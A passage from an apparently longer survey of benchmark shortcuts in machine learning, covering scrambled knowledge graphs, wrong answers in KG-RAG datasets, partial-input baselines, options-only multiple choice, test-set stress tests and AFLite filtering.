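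Raman and colleagues also tested recommender systems, where deletion had the opposite effect. On Last.FM, a music dataset, a network called KGCN scored 55.99 with its true graph on a measure where guessing gives 50. Rewiring every edge left the score at 55.98, but deleting the edges lowered it to 50.96, about the same as having no graph (50.75). KGCN's score evidently depended on having edges, but not on whether they were correct. This is closer to what one would expect of a system that uses the number of edges in a graph rather than the information in them.

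### Shuffled labels in SalKG

Chan and colleagues ran their own scrambling test on CommonsenseQA in two versions. One shuffled the relation labels among all the edges, and the other shuffled the concept names among all the nodes. Besides MHGRN and the Relation Network, they tested PathGen, another network that works with paths.

They also tested SalKG-Coarse, a version of their own method. It runs a model with a graph and a model without one, predicts how useful the graph will be for each answer option, and weights the two models' outputs accordingly. The table gives average accuracy in percent with RoBERTa as the language model. RoBERTa alone scored 69.65%.

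| System | True graph | Relations shuffled | Concepts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN | 73.14 | 67.41 | 67.35 |
| PathGen | 72.58 | 70.08 | 70.51 |
| Relation Network | 71.37 | 68.95 | 70.48 |
| SalKG-Coarse with MHGRN | 73.64 | 72.53 | 71.83 |

Shuffling the relations removes most or all of the gain from each of the three graph networks. This agrees with the earlier CommonsenseQA results and extends them to a stronger language model. Chan and colleagues write at one point that the scrambled versions did better, but every figure they give shows the opposite.

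The drop in accuracy from shuffling concepts may be consistent with the pruning results, in which networks kept their scores without information about which concepts their nodes stood for. If the shuffle came before the program selected each question's small graph, it would also change which question and answer concepts were linked, so even a model that only counts would lose accuracy. Chan and colleagues do not specify when they shuffled the concepts.

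SalKG-Coarse, which combines RoBERTa and MHGRN, keeps 2.9 points of its 4.0-point advantage over RoBERTa when the graph's relations are shuffled. It scores 72.53%, compared with 69.65% for RoBERTa alone and 67.41% for MHGRN with the shuffled graph. This is probably because two separately trained models make different mistakes, so combining them helps even if neither has useful facts. In one comparison with BERT-Base and PathGen, only the model without a graph was right on 9.4% of questions, and only the model with a graph was right on 10.6%. A fair comparison would be against a combination of two models that both lack a graph.

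### Do the highlighted facts explain the answer?

Designers of graph networks often present the edges with the most attention as an explanation of the answer, as with QA-GNN's attention trails. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, call such an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it shows the facts the system used. They argue that highlighted edges cannot be fully faithful, because the language model passes its own representation of the question directly to the final scoring step.

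To estimate how much the graph contributes, Aglionby and Teufel gave each question another question's graph and retrained MHGRN and QA-GNN ten times each. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN's score fell from 70.26% to 69.72%, and MHGRN's fell from 69.71% to 69.07%. On OpenBookQA, MHGRN's score barely changed, and QA-GNN's rose from 62.98% to 65.24%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that the language model can do all of the reasoning and that the highlighted edges are not faithful explanations of the models' reasoning.

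Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. A system trained on irrelevant graphs can learn to ignore them, but this does not prove that a system trained on the right graphs ignores those too. The graph also provided little gain for scrambling to remove, since the experiment's QA-GNN runs averaged about three points below the 73.41% in the 2021 comparison with the counter, and barely above what others have measured for RoBERTa alone. The experiment does show that these systems can do about as well without a relevant graph, which still weakens the case for the claimed mechanism.

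In more direct ablations, they cut the connection from the language model to the final scoring step and stopped the language model from learning during training, so the answers depended mostly on the graph network. QA-GNN then scored 30.46% on CommonsenseQA with the right graphs and 19.50% with the wrong ones, where guessing gives 20%. On OpenBookQA, it scored 40.70% and 25.26%, where guessing gives 25%. The graphs therefore contain usable information, but far too little to account for its usual scores. Highlighted edges would explain this weakened system more faithfully, but it gets most CommonsenseQA questions wrong.

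The highlighted paths are not very plausible either. Raman and colleagues asked three people to rate the top path for each option in 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usefulness of paths on CommonsenseQA averaged 0.081 with the true graph and 0.115 with the learned corruption. Both scores are very low, and the difference between them means little because the raters agreed only slightly with one another.

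### Graph facts in a language model's prompt

Many newer systems retrieve facts from a knowledge graph and write them as text into a language model's prompt, instead of using a graph network. This method is called knowledge-graph-based retrieval-augmented generation (KG-RAG). Researchers usually test it on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), two benchmarks whose answers come from Freebase, a large graph of general facts. WebQSP has 4,737 questions that need up to two links in the graph, and CWQ has 34,689 that need up to four (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG*).

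Unlike the graph networks on OpenBookQA, these systems clearly use the facts they receive. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) studies a system that searches a graph and tries to recover missing facts. It reports that the same language models without a graph did much worse than the system on both benchmarks, even when the system's graph was incomplete. Memory of Freebase facts therefore cannot account for the system's scores.

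Models can answer some questions without being given the facts, though. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) grouped questions about documents by whether the prompt contained all the required evidence. On HotpotQA questions that connect two documents, an ordinary retrieval system got 97.7% right with complete evidence and 34.6% with incomplete evidence. The figures were 84.7% and 58.4% on questions that span scientific papers, and 56.5% and zero on questions about page layouts. The share of questions a model can answer from memory or by guessing thus varies widely between benchmarks, and a gain from retrieval should be measured from that level.

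Missing facts can also make a system perform worse than it would with no graph. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) reports this for Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores the graph step by step. About 70% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came directly from the paths it had explored, and fewer than 10% came from combining those paths with the model's own knowledge, which suggests that the system mostly looks answers up.

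*What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2025) points out that many benchmark questions can be answered directly from a fact already in the graph. Its benchmark, BRINK, removes that fact but keeps others from which a system can infer it. For example, a test might delete the edge from Anna to her grandmother but keep the edges from Anna to her mother and from her mother to the grandmother. In experiments with *GR-Agent*, a system built for incomplete graphs, existing methods consistently lost accuracy when facts were missing. Such a loss is better evidence of weak reasoning when the remaining facts still imply the answer than after random deletion, which may leave a question unanswerable.

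The effect also depends on which facts are removed. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of deletion on 1,050 questions, removing up to 30% of the edges each time and leaving the question and its answer unchanged. It tested graph networks, systems that put graph facts in a prompt, and systems that search the graph in steps. Removing edges at or near the answer did the most damage. Removing edges that touch the question's starting concept but not the answer often made no difference, and sometimes helped.

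This pattern is suspicious because losing the first link in a chain from question to answer should be as harmful as losing the last. Like these systems, one that only looks for a likely answer among the retrieved facts would be hurt mainly by deletions near the answer. But the experiment does not establish that these systems work this way. The edges around the starting concept include background facts outside any chain, and removing those may only reduce clutter. And if an answer loses all its edges, its name disappears from the prompt, which would hurt any system, whether or not it reasons.

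Altering facts tests a model more sharply than removing them, because altered facts can contradict what the model learned in training. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) builds its questions this way. Each question has a table, a passage and a piece of a knowledge graph with altered contents, linked in a chain by shared names. A model should give the new answer if it follows the supplied facts and the old one if it relies on its training.

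### When the stored answers are wrong

A more basic problem with scores on WebQSP and CWQ is that many of the datasets' own answers are wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand and found that only 57% of the answers were correct on average. The figure was 52% for the 100 questions sampled from WebQSP and 49.33% for the 300 from CWQ. The margins of error are about ten and six points respectively, so even at the upper end of each range, more than a third of the answers would be wrong.

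Some of the answers stored in WebQSP are wrong. The answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Others are out of date, such as the one that gives Peru's current president as Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Some questions have no definite answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with children today. Strict matching also adds errors. The stored answer to what the Australian dollar is called is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" would count as wrong.

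Systems can still score well above 50% despite these errors. A system that reads Humala's name from Freebase gets the point, while one with current knowledge loses it. Zou and colleagues report that their best system gave at least one stored answer to 92.87% of WebQSP questions. If 48% of the questions are faulty, at least 41% of all questions must be both faulty and counted as successes. Some of these successes are deserved, since the faults include incomplete answer lists, but part of the score measures agreement with an old database rather than correct answers.

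Correct answers do not guarantee a useful test either. FreeBaseQA scored highest in the audit, with 98.67% correct, but GPT-4o got 90.39% on it without a knowledge graph. MetaQA, where Wang and colleagues also reported that their counter won, had only 20% correct in a sample of 60. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k. They had a language model write questions from Wikidata and ran a database query to confirm each answer. In a sample of 300, 96% were correct. The four-way deletion experiment used this dataset, so wrong answers in the dataset are unlikely to explain the experiment's results.

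WebQSP and CWQ also overlap, because CWQ's makers created its questions by extending WebQSP's. Zou and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that more than half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training set, and vice versa. A system trained on both datasets has therefore been trained on many of its test questions or their variants. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, which leaves out questions whose answers are missing from Freebase, a system called RoG found a stored answer to 88.9% of WebQSP questions after joint training and 84.0% after separate training. Some of this difference may come from the larger training set. Removing the shared questions from the training set and retraining would show how much comes from the overlap.

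## Answering without the passage or the question

Scrambling a knowledge graph tests whether a system needs true facts. In a partial-input test, which is simpler, researchers hide something the question should require, such as the passage it asks about, and measure how often a model still answers correctly. Accuracy above chance shows that the remaining text carries information about the answer, but researchers disagree about how much more it shows.

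### How the test works

Researchers remove either the passage or the question from every training and test example. They then train a new model on what remains and score it on the test examples. With large language models, they often skip the training and put the incomplete example in a prompt.

The baseline for a model that sees only the passage or only the question is the score from always giving the most frequent answer. If one of three labels covers 57% of the examples, a model that scores 57% may have learned nothing from the text it was given.

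### Sentence pairs without the premise

In 2018, two groups applied the test to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI benchmark for this task, its makers showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and adjacent word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which has more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

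The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption, they often used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write a hypothesis that the caption supported, they used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog and "outdoors" for a beach. To write a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample answers included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

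Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label. It scored 69.00% on SNLI and 86.57% on SPR, where the best published result for a model that saw both sentences was 80.6%. The gains relative to the most frequent label were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets with hypotheses written by workers.

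*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also reach high accuracy when language models write the hypotheses, so hasty workers are not the only cause of these biases.

### Reading comprehension without the reading

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models on five reading-comprehension benchmarks with either the passage or the question hidden. They replaced the hidden text rather than deleting it, so that the models could run unchanged. For the passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question. For the question-only test, they randomised the passage, and where a model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

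The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the benchmarks. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences and chooses which of ten candidates is the word missing from the next sentence. Who-did-What and CNN use news articles and ask for a missing name. In SQuAD, the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, and only exact matches count as correct.

| Benchmark | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
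|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models do well on Who-did-What partly by memorising facts about particular people. The earlier CNN dataset prevented this by replacing every name with a neutral marker.

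The fifth benchmark, bAbI, has 20 kinds of short artificial story. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of them, although guessing would score about 50% where the answer is yes or no. On one kind, a model got 60% right without the real question and 39% with it. That result shows a weakness in the model as much as in the benchmark, since a model that does worse with more information has not learned to use it.

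Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN and SQuAD to be the better-built benchmarks. They also asked designers of new systems to publish partial-input scores. Many systems are meant to work by matching the question to the passage more closely, and without these scores nobody can tell whether a gain came from better matching or from using the passage alone.

### Choosing an option without the question

In a multiple-choice benchmark, researchers can hide the question and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four language models this way on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues). The prompts contained between 5 and 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the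 most frequent answer. LLaMA-2 had the largest gain, 33 points, getting 58.5% of HellaSwag right without seeing the scenes. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a program generated the wrong ones, so models may be able to identify many of the correct endings by style alone.

Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **Memory.** They showed the question with four identical or four blank options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. None did much better than the most frequent letter. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the wording of the answers.
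- **Individual options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models gained something from comparing them.
- **Guessing the question.** They had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This did about as well as the plain options-only prompt. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question for an ARC item and chose the correct option, and in 42% of these its question had the same meaning as the hidden one.

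In a further experiment, a smaller model, T5, trained on the answer options alone, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, but on ARC it did only about as well as always choosing the most frequent answer. HellaSwag's options therefore contain patterns that a model can learn from the benchmark itself, while success on ARC seems to require knowledge from earlier training.

Training a model can reveal patterns in the answer options that prompting does not. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. When prompted without this training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A language model had written many of MMLU-Pro's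 extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognise.

### What reasoning models write when the question is missing

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers some evidence of how they choose. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. All 12 scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not. Longer reasoning hardly helped when the question was missing.

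The researchers also classified 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns or tried to work out the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones.

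These percentages do not show that guessing the question led models to the right answer. A model could choose an option for some other reason and then write a question to suit it, and if the option was right, the invented question would often resemble the real one. Balepur and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning. Given only that text, GPT-5 predicted the model's choice more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted an oddity, such as a duplicate of the correct option, the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. The reasoning is therefore consistent with the choices but may not have produced them, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

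Inferring a hidden question takes knowledge and some skill, so it seems wrong to class it with picking the messiest number. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. The tool reports a shortcut only if language models find the answer from the options and also fail to reconstruct the question. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model uses a shortcut when it picks the can as the only drink, but not when it works out that the question is about recycling. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, is stricter and treats any score above chance without the video as evidence of a shortcut.

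The looser rule is fairer to the models, but it can be wrong in both directions. A model that fails to reconstruct the question may still have eliminated three options because it knew they were false, and a model may reconstruct the question only after choosing an answer from a shallow cue. The distinction matters less to a benchmark's makers, because a point that a model can get without the question isn't evidence that it understood the question.

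### A high score does not show how the full model works

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions that ask whether a train leaves before noon, each with a timetable. Fifty are about express trains, 45 of which leave before noon, and fifty are about local trains, 45 of which leave later. A program given only the questions can get 90% right by answering "yes" for every express train and "no" for every local train. A second program looks up the departure time, ignores the type of train and gets 100%. The first program's score shows that most of the questions can be answered correctly without the timetable, but not that the second program ignores it.

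The ten exceptions distinguish the two programs, because the first gets all of them wrong. Gururangan and colleagues made a similar comparison on SNLI. They called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise, then tested three leading models that saw both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

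The gap suggests that the clues help, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But the classifier got every hard example wrong, by definition, and a model that used only the same clues would do almost as badly. A score of 72.7% suggests that the model usually used the premise too. That score is close to the average of about 73% that Srikanth and Rudinger found when they rewrote premises so that the correct label changed. They call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs", which seems right, because such a score is a reason to test the full model but cannot replace that test.

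Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* replaces each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. This almost always makes "neither" the correct label. If a model answered "supports" or "contradicts" before the swap and gives the same answer afterward, it was probably not using the premise. Adding more solved examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on the ordinary test but made it less likely to change its answer after a swap.

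### A low score does not clear a dataset

Now suppose that each timetable and each question is in red or blue ink, and that the colours happen to predict the answer:

| Timetable | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Yes |
| Red | Blue | No |
| Blue | Red | No |
| Blue | Blue | Yes |

If the four combinations are equally common, half of the questions in each colour have the answer "yes", so the ink doesn't help a program that sees only the questions or only the timetables. A program that sees both can get 100% by comparing the colours, without reading any departure times, but a partial-input test would miss this shortcut.

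In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built versions of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label. They then looked for a similar pattern in the real dataset. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.10% right. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had missed.

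In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and the model correctly chose "contradicts" when given the added noun "camera". Feng and colleagues consider such a noun an unintended clue because it would be useless to a person. That is debatable, since people tend to smile at cameras, but the model still saw only one added word, and the task is supposed to require the whole sentence. Feng and colleagues also name SQuAD among the datasets that researchers had approved because of low partial-input scores.

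A low score can also mean that the model had too little training data. The four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found no gain were the smallest of their ten, each with about 10,000 examples or fewer. The hypotheses in these datasets may contain clues that a network would need more examples to find.

Benchmarks are hard to repair because a stronger model may find shortcuts that a weaker one misses. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. Ovcharov gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times, in random order and without the question, and it got 38.3% right. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, along with a few that gave too few usable replies. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but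 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, still without the question.

A model that favors one letter can score above chance, which can look like a leak. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% mainly because it answered A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that always choosing the same letter would average 25%. GPT-5.6 still beat that by 26.5 points, while most of the other 17 models beat it by no more than about three points.

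Some of this success may reflect legal knowledge. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the civil code, so a model that has learned the code can recognise it. A judge should know this wording, but the examination is also meant to test whether a candidate can apply the law to the question. The same test found no leak in LEXam, another legal benchmark, where options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the hidden question.

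### Replacing the options with free answers

Chandak and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should stop trying to write better wrong options. Past attempts have worked poorly. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But a classifier the team trained to answer from the options got 93% of GoldenSwag right, compared with 87% of HellaSwag.

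Their alternative is answer matching. A model answers the question without seeing the options, and a second language model decides whether its answer means the same as the reference answer. They first tried it on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers ordinary software can check. They measured agreement with the software using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave the model credit for problems it could not solve without options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher. A much larger model that judged the answers without seeing the reference answers reached 0.72.

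On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, people also graded the answers, and the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to free-form answers changed the ranking of the models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20%. It cost no more than multiple choice, because models tend to write longer responses when given options, and often start again if their own answer is not listed.

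Answer matching does not work for questions that make sense only with their options, so Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, which shifted the remaining set towards science and mathematics. The method also needs each question to have one correct answer, or a complete list of acceptable ones, so it does not suit tasks such as translation or summarising. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

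The agreement figures compare multiple-choice results with whether a model could produce the answer freely. They show that multiple choice is a poor guide to that ability, which is not the same as reasoning. The fall in scores also doesn't measure how often models used shortcuts, because options make a question easier for legitimate reasons too. For example, a model may notice that its result is not among the options and correct a mistake.

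Having models write their own answers removes the clues in the options but leaves those in the question. In the CommonsenseQA item about Sammy, for example, the question's mention of people gives away the answer, "populated areas".

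## How much of a benchmark simple counts and frequencies can solve

Prompting a model with an incomplete question shows which clues it can already use. A benchmark may also contain clues that a model would find only by studying many questions and answers, such as an answer that comes up far too often. To find these clues, researchers fit simple predictors to the benchmark itself and measure how many questions they answer correctly. Such predictors correctly answer a large share of the questions in some benchmarks about videos, knowledge graphs and logic, but almost none in others.

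### Remembered facts and learned patterns

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortcuts in visual benchmarks into two kinds. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what a model learned in its original training. For example, a model asked how tall the refrigerator in a picture is can give the usual height of a refrigerator. Statistical shortcuts come from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers.

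VSI-Bench, a benchmark of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, has many statistical shortcuts. A program generated most of its questions from templates, and the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. CV-Bench, an image benchmark, also uses templates. Among its questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

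VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers, which favours typical answers even more. It checks each number against ten error limits, from 5% to 50%, and the score is the share of limits the number meets (*ReTAC*, 2026). If the right count is 3, an answer of 2 is off by 33%, so it meets the four widest limits and gets 40% of the credit.

The two kinds of shortcut can lead to the same rule. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model could learn this from ordinary text or from the benchmark's answers. To find out which, researchers have to compare the model's scores before and after training on those answers.

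### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers do this before they release a benchmark. Their test-set stress test has four steps:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the text of the questions and answer options.
2. Split the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a language model on the questions and answers in four parts, then score it on the fifth.
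4. Repeat until each part has served once as the fifth.

Every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the partial credit for the model's answer. Brown and colleagues call this the question's bias score, and a high one suggests that a model can answer the question without the picture. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. Brown and colleagues also subtract the model's zero-shot score, measured before this training, to see how much it learned from the other test questions.

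Before training, a model without the photographs has no particular basis for answering 2 in the quiz where 35 of the 50 "how many" questions have that answer. Training on 80 of the 100 questions would teach it to answer 2 to "how many" questions.

The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a small language model. The last column gives the blind accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning its accuracy without the images. This column is not directly comparable with the others, because it is based on the number of correct choices, while the others are average probabilities.

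| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The gain on CV-Bench may be larger than 13.1 points. Before training, Qwen2-7B often replied with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit a random guess would earn. If they had marked them wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from the model learning the answer format.

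MMStar is a useful comparison because its questions were chosen to require the picture. In an ordinary blind test, Qwen2-7B scores close to the 25% chance level on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raises its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

MMMU, a set of illustrated exam questions from many academic subjects, shows the opposite pattern. Training on its other questions did not help Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% right without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on knowledge from its original training. Scores without visual input also rise with the size of the language model on MMMU, as they would if larger models remember more, but stay flat on VSI-Bench.

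This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Qwen2-7B gained 5.4 points on MMMU when scored by counting correct choices instead of averaging probabilities, so the finding of no gain depends on the scoring method. The test also used only 847 MMMU questions, which may be too few for a small model to learn a subtle pattern. GPT-4o may have picked some answers by comparing the options, which requires neither specific facts nor training on MMMU.

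A model can also learn statistical shortcuts without ever seeing the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. A developer who measured only the gain with videos could easily mistake it for better spatial reasoning.

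### Finding the pattern with a random forest

A language model's score does not show which pattern it learned. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of simple checks on their features, such as whether an object's average size exceeds some value. The features, which the researchers wrote by hand for each question type, include the objects named in the question, how often an option is correct in the training parts, and the average size of an object in those parts.

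The forest scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0 for a baseline that gives the most frequent answer to each type of question. On CV-Bench it scored 56.1, compared with 41.8 for guessing. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

On questions about the size of an object, the forest scored 61.4, about twice the frequency baseline's 29.9. One of its six features, the average size of that kind of object on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 96.8% of the feature importance. In effect, the forest answers with the typical size. This works well for dishwashers and beds but poorly for ceiling lights, whose sizes average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Benchmark makers could remove this shortcut by dropping objects that hardly vary in size or by choosing more unusual examples of them.

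Hand-made features can accidentally leak the answer. Brown and colleagues had features that looked up how often the held-out question's correct answer occurred in the training parts, and they excluded these from the results. To detect such leaks, they suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out part and confirming that none of its features change.

Random splitting also inflates the forest's score somewhat, because questions about the same room can end up in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept all questions about a room together, the forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8. Qwen2-7B's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the language model learned applies to new rooms.

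### Removing the predictable questions

Once each question has a bias score, an obvious remedy is to delete the questions with the highest scores. The method descends from AFLite, an algorithm that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced to build a benchmark of commonsense questions. Each question asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. AFLite first converts every question into a list of numbers with a language model, then repeats these steps:

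1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
2. For each question, compute the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
3. Delete the 500 questions with the highest shares, provided they are at least 75%.
4. Stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In one deleted pair, a monkey loved some balls and ignored some blocks because he found them exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. Neither word gives the answer away by itself, so a filter based on single words would probably miss the pattern.

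AFLite left 12,282 questions, less than a third of the total. To check that it did more than shrink the dataset, Sakaguchi and colleagues also deleted questions at random. They then compared the language model's representations of questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two groups look the same. Random deletion lowered the divergence only from 2.53 to 2.51, while AFLite lowered it to 0.12.

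Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to other benchmarks in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. The table shows percentage accuracy on SNLI, the benchmark of sentence pairs, with RoBERTa as the language model.

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa, both sentences | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (550,000 training pairs) | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random subset (92,000) | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
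| Filtered by AFLite (92,000) | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

Repeating the deletion matters because removing some examples changes which of the remaining ones are predictable. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

The 30-point drop overstates how much RoBERTa had relied on shortcuts. The filter used RoBERTa's own representations, so AFLite removed the examples that RoBERTa found easy. When the filter used an older, weaker model instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9%. Human accuracy also fell by about ten points, which suggests that AFLite removed many examples that were easy even without shortcuts. Better evidence of RoBERTa's reliance on shortcuts comes from a separate set of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong label. RoBERTa got 46.3% of these right after training on filtered data, compared with 28.2%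 after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset the same size as the filtered one.

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite into what they call iterative bias pruning, which deletes a batch of questions, recomputes the bias scores and repeats. The main change is that their predictors are never given the picture, while AFLite's classifiers usually get the whole question. AFLite can therefore delete an example because it is easy to reason about, whereas iterative bias pruning targets questions that a model can answer without the picture.

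### The debiased version of VSI-Bench

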